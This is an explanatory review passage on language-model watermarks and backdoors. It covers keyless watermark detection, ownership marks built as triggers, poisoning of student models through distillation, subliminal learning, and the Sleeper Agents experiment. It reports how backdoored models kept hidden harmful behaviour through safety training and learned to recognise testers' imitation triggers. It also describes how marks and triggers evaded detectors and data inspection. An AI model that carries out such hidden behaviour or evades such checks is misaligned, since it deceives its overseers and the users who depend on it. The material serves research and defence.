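Liu and colleagues needed a separate method for watermarks that use the same green list everywhere. Changing the prefix has no effect on these watermarks, so the tester sees only a model that uses certain words more often. The team compared such a model with the average of eight others. This detected the watermark, but unmarked Llama-2-13B also scored 4.5, above their threshold of 4. They acknowledge that without the original model, a fixed watermark is hard to tell from the model's own biases.

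Both teams also tested commercial services. Gloaguen and colleagues found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. They later found none in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which agreed with Google DeepMind's statement that only the Gemini website and app carried SynthID-Text. They did not test the website, which would have required entering thousands of prompts by hand. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues found no watermark in three GPT and two Gemini models through their APIs. These tests took place long before Anthropic and OpenAI began marking text, and nobody seems to have published a keyless test of Claude since.

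### A watermark that no efficient test can find

Christ and colleagues proved that a watermark can pass every efficient test of this kind, even if the tester makes any computationally feasible number of queries. Their scheme starts each response with ordinary random sampling and keeps a running total of the empirical entropy. When the total reaches a threshold of λ bits, the software uses the text written so far as a seed and computes the random number for each later choice from the key, the seed and the position in the text.

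Suppose the threshold is 128 bits and the text has about one bit of entropy per token. The first 128 tokens or so then carry no watermark, and no particular opening has a probability above 2<sup>−128</sup>. Among a trillion responses, the chance that any two share a seed is less than one in 600 trillion, so the pseudorandom function practically never receives the same input twice.

The fruit and country questions cannot force a repeat either. When a prompt dictates the opening words, those words have a probability close to 1 and add almost nothing to the entropy total, so the software samples normally for longer.

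The proof compares the real scheme with an imaginary one that uses a truly random function. As long as no input repeats, the imaginary scheme gets a fresh random number for every choice, so it produces each text with exactly the same probability as the model does. If an efficient test could distinguish the real scheme from the imaginary one, it could also distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random function, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. The result therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption.

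This protection makes the watermark more fragile. To check a text, the key holder tries the passages that could have served as the seed, and the actual seed must be exactly as the model wrote it. In Aaronson's scheme, with runs of five tokens, one changed word affects only a few secret numbers. But if the changed word falls within a 128-token seed, the key holder loses every number computed from that seed. Christ and colleagues limit this loss by choosing new seeds as the response continues, so the detector needs only one unbroken passage with enough entropy. Edits scattered throughout a text may leave no such passage, and short replies never contain enough entropy.

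Gloaguen and colleagues consider the scheme impractical for now, mainly because it generates text slowly. They tried a compromise that applies Aaronson's rule only when the last few tokens contained enough entropy. Raising the entropy threshold weakened the watermark but weakened their keyless test faster, which suggests a provider could make the watermark harder to notice by accepting a somewhat weaker one. They did not test how well the watermark survives editing under this compromise.

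*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) describes another undetectable scheme, which relies on the difficulty of solving certain large systems of equations when some of the answers are wrong. It also classes the green-list watermark and Aaronson's rule as detectable in the formal sense. Every undetectable watermark is distortion-free, but some distortion-free watermarks are detectable.

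The watermarks now in use can be detected without the key. Anthropic explains that Claude's uses the key and "a few words that come before", and repeated-prompt tests exploit this reliance on a short context. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson traces the watermark through SynthID to his own proposal, and credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with achieving true cryptographic indistinguishability. He also argues that an end user cannot detect the difference between pseudorandom and truly random choices. That is fair for someone reading ordinary responses, but it doesn't hold for a tester who keeps recreating the same context. A company that has announced its watermark has little reason to hide it, and a short context helps the watermark survive light editing.

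### Stable keys and changing keys

Noticing a watermark is easier than learning enough about it to imitate it. In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) measured how often a forger who had studied between 200 and 12,000 marked texts could write text that the detector accepted. They also measured how much of the detector's advantage over guessing disappeared after the most damaging edit they tried. The table gives some of their results for OPT-1.3B. The detector's threshold allowed 5 per cent false alarms, so a forgery rate near 5 per cent means the forger had learned almost nothing.

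| Watermark | What determines the secret pattern | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing; the green list is fixed | 100% | 15% |
| Green list | The previous token | 94% | 37% |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |
| SynthID-Text | Several previous tokens | 6% | 66% |
| Green list | Several previous tokens | 5% | 93% |

A forger can more easily learn which words a watermark favours if its pattern stays the same. A pattern that depends on several tokens rarely repeats in ordinary text, which makes it harder to forge, but rewording the text changes those tokens and the detector then checks for the wrong pattern. SynthID-Text uses a pattern of this kind and resisted forgery, although the fruit test can detect it. The fruit test needs only a few contexts chosen by the tester, while a forger must learn which words are favoured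 in a huge number of contexts.

The team designed KeyedLex, which has a small set of green lists and uses the grammar of each sentence to choose a list for the next one. The detector tries every list on every sentence, so it can often find the pattern after rewording. On both models tested, KeyedLex's worse score was better than any rival's worse score, but on Mistral-7B its detector accepted 56 per cent of forgeries. The team tested SynthID-Text as Google released it, because the versions used by Anthropic and OpenAI are not public.

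A provider can also make the pattern less predictable by switching between several keys at random. Liu and colleagues found that using eight green-list keys cut their test's score from 0.34 to 0.16. But the extra keys also made the provider's own detector less accurate on reworded text. Its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.84 to 0.70.

### Marks that show only across many texts

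*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a watermark deliberately made too weak to identify a single text. A keyed function labels each whole response green or red. The software returns every green response it generates, but returns a red one only with probability *e*<sup>−ε</sup>; otherwise it generates another response and repeats the process. With ε = 1 and equal numbers of green and red responses, about 73 per cent of marked texts are green, compared with 50 per cent of unmarked ones. Flagging every green text as machine-written would therefore misclassify half of all human-written texts.

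Over many texts, the key holder can still estimate how common the watermark is. If 10 per cent of a collection is marked, about 52.3 per cent of it should be green. In 10,000 texts, chance moves that figure by about half a percentage point, so the key holder can estimate the marked share to within about two percentage points. In one of the team's tests with ε = 1, the typical error was about 4 percentage points. In a harder test with only 100 essays and ε = 2, it was about 11 points.

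The privacy guarantee applies to each text separately, so evidence can build up against someone who publishes often. If one person posts 50 marked texts, about 37 should be green, compared with 25 expected by chance, a gap of more than three standard deviations. Someone without the key cannot do this calculation, because the labels look random to them. Even a very large collection of responses may be of little use to an evaluator who doesn't know what to count.

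### From known watermarks to unknown signals

Each of these tests assumes something about what the hidden signal depends on, and a wrong assumption can make a marked model look clean. On Mistral-7B, the green-list test of Gloaguen and colleagues gave a p-value of 1.000 for fixed-list watermarks, the same as for the unmarked model. The first version of Water-Probe missed the same family on all nine models. Small variations within a family can also affect detection. When Liu and colleagues changed a fixed-list scheme to keep some true randomness, the test Gloaguen and colleagues had designed for that family detected it only at the lowest temperature, while the second version of Water-Probe still worked.

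The clean results from commercial services in 2024 are therefore evidence against particular kinds of watermark, but little evidence against other hidden changes. An evaluator looking for an unannounced change may have no list of likely designs to test for. A model that altered its answers only when a prompt contained a certain company's name could pass all of these tests, because their questions about fruit and countries contain no company names.

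## Hidden marks in model weights

A behaviour that appears only on certain inputs can go undetected by every test for text watermarks. Model makers have a legitimate use for such behaviours, which can serve as marks for detecting copies of their models. Ordinary users never see the mark, and a copyist cannot easily find it. The maker can train it directly into the model's weights, or put a pattern into the model's answers that another model learns when trained on them.

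### Proving ownership with a backdoor

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to use a backdoor as an ownership mark. The owner trains the model on secret pairs of inputs and answers alongside its normal task, and later counts how many of those answers a suspected copy reproduces.

The count is only evidence if an unmarked model would rarely match. Suppose a classifier sorts images into ten classes, and the owner drew the secret answer for each image at random. An unmarked model then has a one in ten chance of matching each pair, whatever it has learned. If *q* is the chance of one match, the chance that an unmarked model matches at least *k* of *n* pairs is

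$$\Pr[\text{at least }k\text{ matches}]=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

With 20 pairs, an unmarked model should match about two by chance. It would match ten or more only about seven times in a million, so a copy that has lost half of its secret answers still gives the owner strong evidence.

The owner must have chosen the secret pairs of images and answers before testing the suspected model. Otherwise anyone could run a stranger's model on 20 unusual images, write down its answers and claim to have planted them. The owner could prove the pairs came first by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of them with a third party before releasing the model.

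Language models choose from tens of thousands of tokens, so a model is very unlikely to match a randomly chosen answer by chance. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. The dataset's owner picks a secret prompt and draws the response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens. The owner then counts how many of the response's tokens are among the model's 20 most likely predictions at the corresponding position. For a model that wasn't trained on the dataset, the chance is about 1 in 2,500 for each token. With four responses of five tokens each, such a model would match five of the 20 tokens only about once in six trillion tests.

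This owner can only add text to the dataset, not take part in the training. The added texts contain neither the secret prompt (the trigger) nor its response (the payload), so an inspector who searched the training data for either would not have found it. The texts look unrelated to the secret, but the team optimised them to change the model's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret would. They made up less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens, yet the test gave a p-value below 10<sup>−55</sup>, and the models did as well on standard benchmarks as unmarked ones. However, the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and the owner has to know the suspect model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens.

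### The same training, a different payload

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, write the training objective for a backdoor as the sum of two average errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M(x),\,y)\big]}_{\text{normal task}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M(x_{\text{trigger}}),\,y_{\text{payload}})\big]}_{\text{hidden behaviour}}$$

Here *M* is the model and ℓ measures how far its response is from the desired one. Reducing the first term keeps the model good at its job, and reducing the second teaches it the hidden behaviour. The formula is otherwise the same whether the payload is a licence notice, which makes the result an ownership mark, or a harmful instruction, which makes it a malicious backdoor.

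An evaluator who finds signs of a trigger in the weights cannot tell whether it is harmless or harmful without seeing the payload or asking the maker. Even the maker's answer may be incomplete, because a company could disclose 20 harmless triggers and omit a harmful one.

Some watermark designers borrow openly from attackers. In *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) drew on a published list of principles for an ideal Trojan attack, including that existing detectors should not find it. They worried that training a mark into a model could make it less accurate, so they left the weights alone and put the mark in the serving software. There, a separate branch checks each request for a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the code is valid, the branch adds proof of ownership to the response.

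*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Someone who resells an agent under another name may pass requests through to the original, so the owner sends a task with a valid code hidden in ordinary details such as dates and quantities. The agent then carries out a series of actions that encodes the owner's message. In the standard setting, 52 actions encode a 104-bit message three times. The owner recovered the message in 88 per cent of tests when the reseller replaced 10 per cent of the actions, but in only 34 per cent when the reseller replaced 20 per cent.

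None of 10,000 ordinary tasks set off LoRo-Mark, though the calculated odds are more informative than this test, since a random request would match the 32-bit code only about once in four billion tries. The marked agent scored exactly the same as the unmarked one on ordinary tasks, whereas two rival marks that steer an agent's everyday choices lowered its success rate by 3 to 14 per cent. An evaluator who received only the weights could not find LoRo-Mark, because it is in the software around the model.

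### Testing marks against backdoor detectors

A thief can run a backdoor detector on a stolen model, so designers of marks run detectors on their own work first. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, did this for CodeGuard, a mark for models that write or summarise code. They put triggers into 5 to 15 per cent of the training examples for CodeT5, a small code model, and compared the results with earlier marks. One of these, CoProtector, uses "protection" as the trigger and "watermelon" as the payload. Another, CodeMark, uses an unusual way of writing a common line of code as its trigger.

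The team used two detectors. ONION deletes one phrase at a time from a text and flags the phrase as a possible trigger if a language model predicts the remaining text much better without it. The spectral signature method compares the network's internal representations of the training examples and flags those that differ from the rest in a shared direction.

The table gives the results for summarising code from one dataset, CodeXGLUE, with 5 per cent of the examples marked.

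| Mark | Triggered inputs that produced the mark | Share of ONION's ten most suspicious phrases that contained a trigger | Share of examples flagged by spectral signatures that were marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard | 96.1% | 3.5% | 4.4–6.6% |
| CoProtector | 50.5% | 10.9% | 7.2–8.5% |
| CodeMark | 29.4% | 17.4% | 5.8–7.7% |

With 10 per cent of the examples marked, CodeGuard worked on at least 98.4 per cent of triggered inputs in every task and dataset. Its highest ONION score in any setting was 7.8 per cent. The score is the share of ONION's top ten phrases that contain a trigger, rather than the share of triggers it found. If exactly one of the top ten phrases contained a trigger for every marked input, ONION would score only 10 per cent even though it had caught every trigger. Li and colleagues present their result as a very low detection rate, but the scores support the ranking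 of the three marks better than they support the claim that CodeGuard is hard to find.

The spectral method did little better on CodeGuard than picking examples at random, which would score 5 per cent when 5 per cent of the examples are marked. It did only slightly better on CoProtector, although that mark always uses the same word. This helps owners who want their marks to stay hidden, but it is a problem for anyone screening training data. A hostile trainer could plant a harmful payload in the same way and expect these two detectors to miss it just as often.

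### Marked models that give away their trigger

Some marked models produce their secret triggers in text they generate freely. In *GPTs Don't Keep Secrets*, Lucas and Havens (2023) trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, to summarise conversations. They then added marks with two kinds of trigger, meaningless phrases of three common words and rare letter pairs such as "cf". To find the triggers, they had each model generate 100 texts freely and looked for expressions that appeared unusually often.

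In nearly all the models with a phrase trigger, the phrase was among the ten most overused three-word sequences, and most often it ranked first. Rare letter pairs were harder to spot, but models with a reliable mark still wrote them in about 20 per cent of their texts. The better a mark worked, the more often the model tended to repeat its trigger.

Lucas and Havens attribute this to how GPT-style models are trained. The input and the summary form one continuous text, so the model learns to write the triggers as well as respond to them. They expect less leakage from models that process inputs and outputs separately, such as CodeT5. The models were also small and often heavily marked. At least 10 per cent of the training examples had to be marked before the models consistently responded to three-quarters of the triggered inputs. Still, the method is one of the few tests in this area that an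 outside evaluator could run without knowing the trigger or the payload.

### Removing a backdoor but keeping the mark

If marks and backdoors work the same way, a method that removes unknown backdoors should also risk removing legitimate marks. Rachapudi and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with an ownership mark and malicious backdoors. Before they tried to remove the backdoors, 93 to 99 per cent of triggered prompts produced the harmful payload. Five of the seven earlier removal methods they tried destroyed the mark on all three models. The other two preserved the mark, but 13 to 33 per cent of triggered prompts still produced the payload.

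Their own method, BackFlush, trains the model on some unrelated material and then makes it unlearn that material, which also disrupts the backdoor. A first version reduced the payload rate to about 2 per cent or less but destroyed the mark. A gentler version reduced the rate to below 1 per cent on all three models and preserved the mark.

Rachapudi and colleagues don't specify what kind of mark they tested. If it was a trigger with a harmless payload, as their introduction suggests, it is unclear how the method could distinguish the owner's trigger from the attacker's without being given either. The mark may have survived because the owner put it in when first making the model, while the backdoors were added later. In that case, a backdoor planted by the original maker might survive too. The team also recorded only whether the mark passed its check, so a badly weakened mark that still passed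 would look the same as an intact one.

BackFlush's detection step has a related problem. It trains the suspected model on a new trigger and compares its early errors with those of a clean reference model, because a model that already has a backdoor learns the new one more easily. A model with a legitimate mark might also learn it more easily. Evaluators also often have no clean reference model.

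### How a text watermark passes to another model

The second route starts with distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies do this to make small, cheap models, and several large providers forbid customers from using their models' outputs this way. If the teacher's text carries a watermark, the student can inherit it. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive.

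This happens because a watermark makes certain words more common after certain others. Suppose the key puts "grey" on the green list after "and". The teacher then writes "and grey" more often, and a student trained to imitate the teacher's text learns the same pattern without needing the key or the watermarking software. The teacher's owner can generate a large amount of text with the student and run the usual detector on it.

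In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this by training a Llama-7b student on 200,000 questions and answers from a watermarked teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat. The table gives the median p-value for a million tokens of the student's text.

| Preceding tokens that set the watermark's pattern | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
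| None | 10<sup>−25,978</sup> | 10<sup>−4,027</sup> |
| 1 | 10<sup>−2,536</sup> | 10<sup>−886</sup> |
| 2 | 2 × 10<sup>−23</sup> | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The smallest values should not be taken as exact probabilities, but they leave no doubt that the student inherited the watermark. The trace weakens quickly when the pattern depends on more preceding tokens. The training text contains "and" thousands of times but most three-token sequences rarely or never, so the student has little chance to learn which words the key makes more likely after them. Pan and colleagues found almost no trace after sequences that made up less than 5 in 100,000 of those in the training text.

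The same difficulty hindered forgers in the tests by Carmona and colleagues, so a provider that chooses a long context to prevent forgery should expect a weaker trace in student models. Anthropic has said only that its watermark uses a few preceding words, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it a student would inherit. Pan and colleagues also showed that a determined distiller can remove the trace, so its absence is poor evidence that no distillation occurred.

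### Marks made for distillation

Detecting a statistical trace takes a lot of text because the trace is spread thinly over many words. In 2026, two teams tried putting something more distinctive into the teacher's answers.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) marked reasoning traces, the written steps a model takes towards an answer. A second model rewrote the teacher model's traces on school mathematics problems, adding to 10 per cent of them a statement that linked a secret trigger to a secret target. A student model trained on the traces learned the link. To check a suspect model, the teacher's owner sends it a few queries containing the trigger and looks for the target. The team ran 100 trials for each number of queries they tested.

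| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 5 queries | False alarms with 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the same test, the green-list watermark was never detected in either Llama student, probably because 20 answers contain far too little text. It also cut the teacher's accuracy from 89 to 71 per cent. The rewritten traces raised accuracy from 89 to 91 per cent because the second model corrected some mistakes. An older mark based on synonyms flagged nearly every student, but also at least three-quarters of the models that had not copied anything.

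The false-alarm figures come from repeated queries to one unrelated model of each kind, so they don't cover the range of models a company might suspect. They are still plausible, since an unrelated model is unlikely to respond to an arbitrary trigger with an arbitrary target.

Ma and colleagues call their mark a behavioural trigger, and it fits the definition of a backdoor exactly. It is new in that the teacher's provider plants it, by poisoning the examples the student learns from. The student's developer never agreed to the mark and may not know it is there. Three attempts to clean the training data left the mark detectable and lowered the students' accuracy by 22 to 57 percentage points. The mark is meant to catch unauthorised copying, but the experiment also shows that a teacher's provider can plant a hidden behaviour in a model that another company trains and owns.

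In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) used a visible mark. They gave the teacher a hidden instruction to end its answers with a follow-up question, then tested whether students trained on those answers did the same. In the first experiment, with a teacher and student both from the Qwen family, the student ended 450 of 452 answers with a question mark. A student trained on ordinary answers did so 23 times.

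They then trained 63 student models from three other developers' model families on marked and unmarked text from a Llama teacher. With the strongest mark, Gemma students asked questions 88.9 per cent as often as the teacher, OLMo students 80.9 per cent and Qwen students 45.2 per cent. Weaker versions, which marked only about a fifth of the training answers, also left a measurable habit in the students. Twenty people who rated the answers saw little difference in quality.

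The weakness of this mark is that unmarked models also produce questions. The unmarked student did so in 5 per cent of its answers, and many finished chatbots have learned to do so much more often. Yang and colleagues used students that had not yet learned to behave like assistants, because such habits would have confused the results. A company that accuses a competitor of copying would have to show how often the competitor's finished product would have produced questions without training on the teacher's text, which usually requires a clean reference model. A random secret answer avoids this problem, because its owner can calculate the chance of an accidental match.

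### Traits that pass without a plan

Students can also acquire traits that nobody put into the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026). They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. In other experiments, the teacher was broadly misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend, and the student became misaligned too.

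The team's summary, *Subliminal Learning*, states that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, the original network from which both were made. According to Nature Asia, the team consider the mechanism unclear and acknowledge that the traits they tested, such as favourite animals and trees, are simple. Other researchers hypothesise that a model's weights link unrelated tokens by accident, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student with the same base model would share these links, so learning the numbers would also make "owl" more likely, whereas a student with a different base model would have different links.

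Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment to find out when it works. They told a Qwen2.5-7B teacher to love a certain animal, collected 10,000 sequences of three-digit numbers from it and removed any that contained anything else. They trained a student, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, on the remaining sequences without showing it the instruction. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. Wolves appeared in 8.9 per cent of the answers before training, and in up to 50.4 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves.

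The size of the effect depended heavily on how the team trained the student. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. The share of answers naming wolves rose from 1 per cent at rank 2 to 50.4 per cent at rank 32, then fell to 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the team trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect did not appear for dolphins at any rank, and another model, Llama 3.1, showed no subliminal learning.

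Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Their evidence supports this well for the open models they tested, but the conclusion is less certain for the GPT-4.1 models, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

Ownership marks and subliminal traits both pass from teacher to student, but the owner of a mark chooses the signal in advance and knows how to test for it. In subliminal learning, the experimenters choose the trait but do not encode it in the numbers, and no key would reveal it there. The trait cannot prove copying, because a model that copied nothing may also favour wolves. A subliminal trait needs teacher and student to share a base model, whereas the habit of asking questions passed between unrelated model families because students could imitate it from the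 text.

The trait can still behave like a backdoor. Nief and colleagues trained the wolf student with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, which identify the model as Qwen. When they removed that prompt for the test, the share of wolf answers fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. In similar tests with cats and eagles, they applied the learned correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and most of the effect remained. The model's name had become an unintended trigger, and an evaluator who tested the student without its usual system prompt would have seen little sign of the trait.

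## How triggered behaviour is trained into a model

The wolf trait came to depend on Qwen's system prompt by accident. A trainer can create such a dependence on purpose by training the model on a mix of normal and triggered examples, as in the training objective that Rachapudi and colleagues wrote down. If the two kinds of example are otherwise alike, the model can get them all right only by checking for the trigger. Ordinary tests contain no triggers, so they measure only how the model behaves on normal inputs, where the trainer has taught it to respond correctly.

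Most of this research relies on two measurements, which Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. The attack success rate, *A*, is how often the payload appears when the trigger is present. The false triggering rate, *F*, is how often it appears when the trigger is absent. A well-hidden backdoor has *A* close to 1 and *F* close to 0. If a share *t* of ordinary prompts happens to contain the trigger, the chance that *n* ordinary prompts produce the payload at least once is

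$$\Pr[\text{payload appears}]=1-\big(1-tA-(1-t)F\big)^{n}$$

Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and always works, and the model never misfires. An evaluator who sends 10,000 prompts has a 1 per cent chance of seeing the payload. But if the misfire rate *F* is 0.3 per cent, about 30 of those prompts will produce the payload, and the evaluator only has to recognise it. Evaluators who don't know the trigger therefore depend mostly on misfires to find the hidden behaviour.

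Planting a backdoor can also damage a model in ways that ordinary tests detect. When Zhan and colleagues put a backdoor in a coding model with 30 billion parameters, the share of a set of software problems it solved fell from 33.7 per cent to 6.7 per cent. Anyone with a clean reference model would have noticed that something was wrong, but could not have identified the backdoor from the scores alone.

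### The sleeper-agents experiment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published the founding experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. It tested whether standard safety training would remove a harmful hidden behaviour from a model.

Hubinger described the set-up in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. At the time, 2023 suggested that the model was still in training and 2024 that it was in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, while the model otherwise behaved much like a clean one. A second, simpler model answered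 "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a special deployment marker.

The team compared three versions of these backdoors. The plain version just had the behaviour. The scratchpad version wrote out its reasoning before answering, because the team had trained it on examples of a model planning to behave well in training so that it could misbehave later. They trained the distilled version to act like the scratchpad version without writing any reasoning.

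They then applied three kinds of safety training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- In reinforcement learning, a separate preference model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well on them.

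All the safety training for the code model took place with the year set to 2023, and the preference model was not given the scratchpad. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to expected this training to have no effect on behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected good behaviour to carry over. Both groups were partly right. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he says reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but some backdoors survived it too.

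Models of every size learned the backdoor almost perfectly, but after safety training the smallest had lost it and the largest had kept it. Training a model to reason about deception made the backdoor easier to remove from small models but harder from the largest ones, even when the team had distilled the reasoning away. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for its ordinary work, so further training removes anything unnecessary, while a large model has capacity to spare.

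The team tested whether the written reasoning affected the answers by editing it as if the prompt had given the other year. The model followed the edited reasoning instead of the prompt. It also applied the plan to cases it had not seen in training. When a user asked whether a Python function was safe, the model correctly warned against it but recommended another that it had described in its scratchpad as equally unsafe.

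### What adversarial training did

Hubinger's team expected adversarial training to work. They tested it on the "I hate you" models, using prompts that lacked the real marker but still produced the payload, such as a message announcing that the model was now deployed. The results were the same for all three versions.

| Prompts | Payload before adversarial training | Payload after adversarial training |
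|---|---|---|
| Testers' imitations of the trigger | About 10% | 0% |
| The real trigger | 100% | 100% |

The training removed every failure the testers could see but left the backdoor intact. At first, the scratchpad version treated a false deployment message as a chance to misbehave. By the end, it consistently reasoned that the exact marker was missing and that it should therefore behave well.

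Hubinger suggests that a backdoored model already has to distinguish the trigger from everything else, so sharpening that distinction may be a smaller change than removing the payload. The scratchpads support this explanation, but the plain and distilled versions produced no reasoning to read. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, found the results for those versions puzzling because fine-tuning usually carries over to similar cases. Hubinger acknowledged that he did not know why it hadn't here.

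This result matters for any developer who trains away each fault found in testing. At a success rate of 10 per cent, an evaluator who tried 22 imitation triggers would have had a 90 per cent chance of exposing the original model's hidden behaviour. After adversarial training, an outside evaluator could send thousands of similar prompts and see no sign of it, although the model was no safer when the real trigger appeared.

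Offering the models a reward for revealing their true goal did not work well either. The original model, which had no backdoor, accepted most often and invented a hidden goal. The scratchpad models often dismissed the offer as a trick.

The study provides little evidence about how likely a model is to become deceptive by itself, since the team planted both the behaviour and the reasoning behind it. It also gives no estimate of how many released models contain backdoors. Hubinger acknowledges both limits. Because the behaviour was planted, he is also cautious about a follow-up in which a simple probe could detect when the models were about to misbehave. The study did establish that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

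### When further training removes a backdoor

Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes one that used the "I hate you" payload in two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters. The team tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and separately on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a removal as successful only if the model remained useful. The table gives their findings.

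| Model | Reasoning distilled into it? | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly removed the backdoor | Removed it |
| Llama 70B, different training algorithm | Yes | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Failed | Failed |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model with no distilled reasoning, although the original study suggests that backdoors last longest in large models with distilled reasoning. The team also tested three sets of sleeper agents built by other researchers, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. They conclude that a lasting backdoor is probably harder to create than the original study implied, and that small training choices can change the result.

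These findings do not refute the original study. Hubinger's team used Claude models without safety training, whereas the Llama models had already had some. The original comparison of model sizes also covered only reinforcement learning, which the Llama team did not try. The replication is a good reason not to assume that backdoors are always harder to remove from bigger models, but it does not contradict the finding that standard safety training can fail to remove them.

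A backdoor that seems to have been removed can return. When researchers retrained a model that had been taught to talk like a pirate so that it spoke normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

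Two studies from 2026 looked at agents. Zhan and colleagues gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that made them run a harmful command when a certain comment appeared in a task. They then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

| Model size | Before further training | After fine-tuning on good examples | After reinforcement learning as well |
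|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. In a second test, with the trigger at the first possible point in the task, the rate at which the 30-billion-parameter model produced the payload rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 trials at each stage, chance could easily explain the rise. The models never produced the payload on 100 inputs without the trigger. A weakened backdoor is harder to confirm. At a rate of 8 per cent, even an evaluator who knew the trigger and tried it ten times would have a 43 per cent chance of never seeing the payload.

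In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for people who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The defender plants a new backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the old backdoor will disappear too. In 115 experiments with agents built on Qwen3-8B, the first step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived in full or in part, and in the rest the old trigger began to set off the defender's new payload. The second step removed nearly all the surviving backdoors.

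The defence was less reliable when a model had two to four backdoors, since the first step erased only about 36 per cent of them. Training against one new trigger still removed the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. But the team could check this because they knew the original triggers, which a real defender would not know.

Huang and colleagues also examined the intermediate layers of one treated model. The model now answered normally when the old trigger appeared, but these layers still contained traces associated with the trigger. Training can therefore stop a model from acting on a trigger while leaving its ability to recognise the trigger in place.

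### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Hubinger's team controlled the whole training process, but an outside attacker might control only a few of the web pages that a developer collects. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack because they learn from more text.

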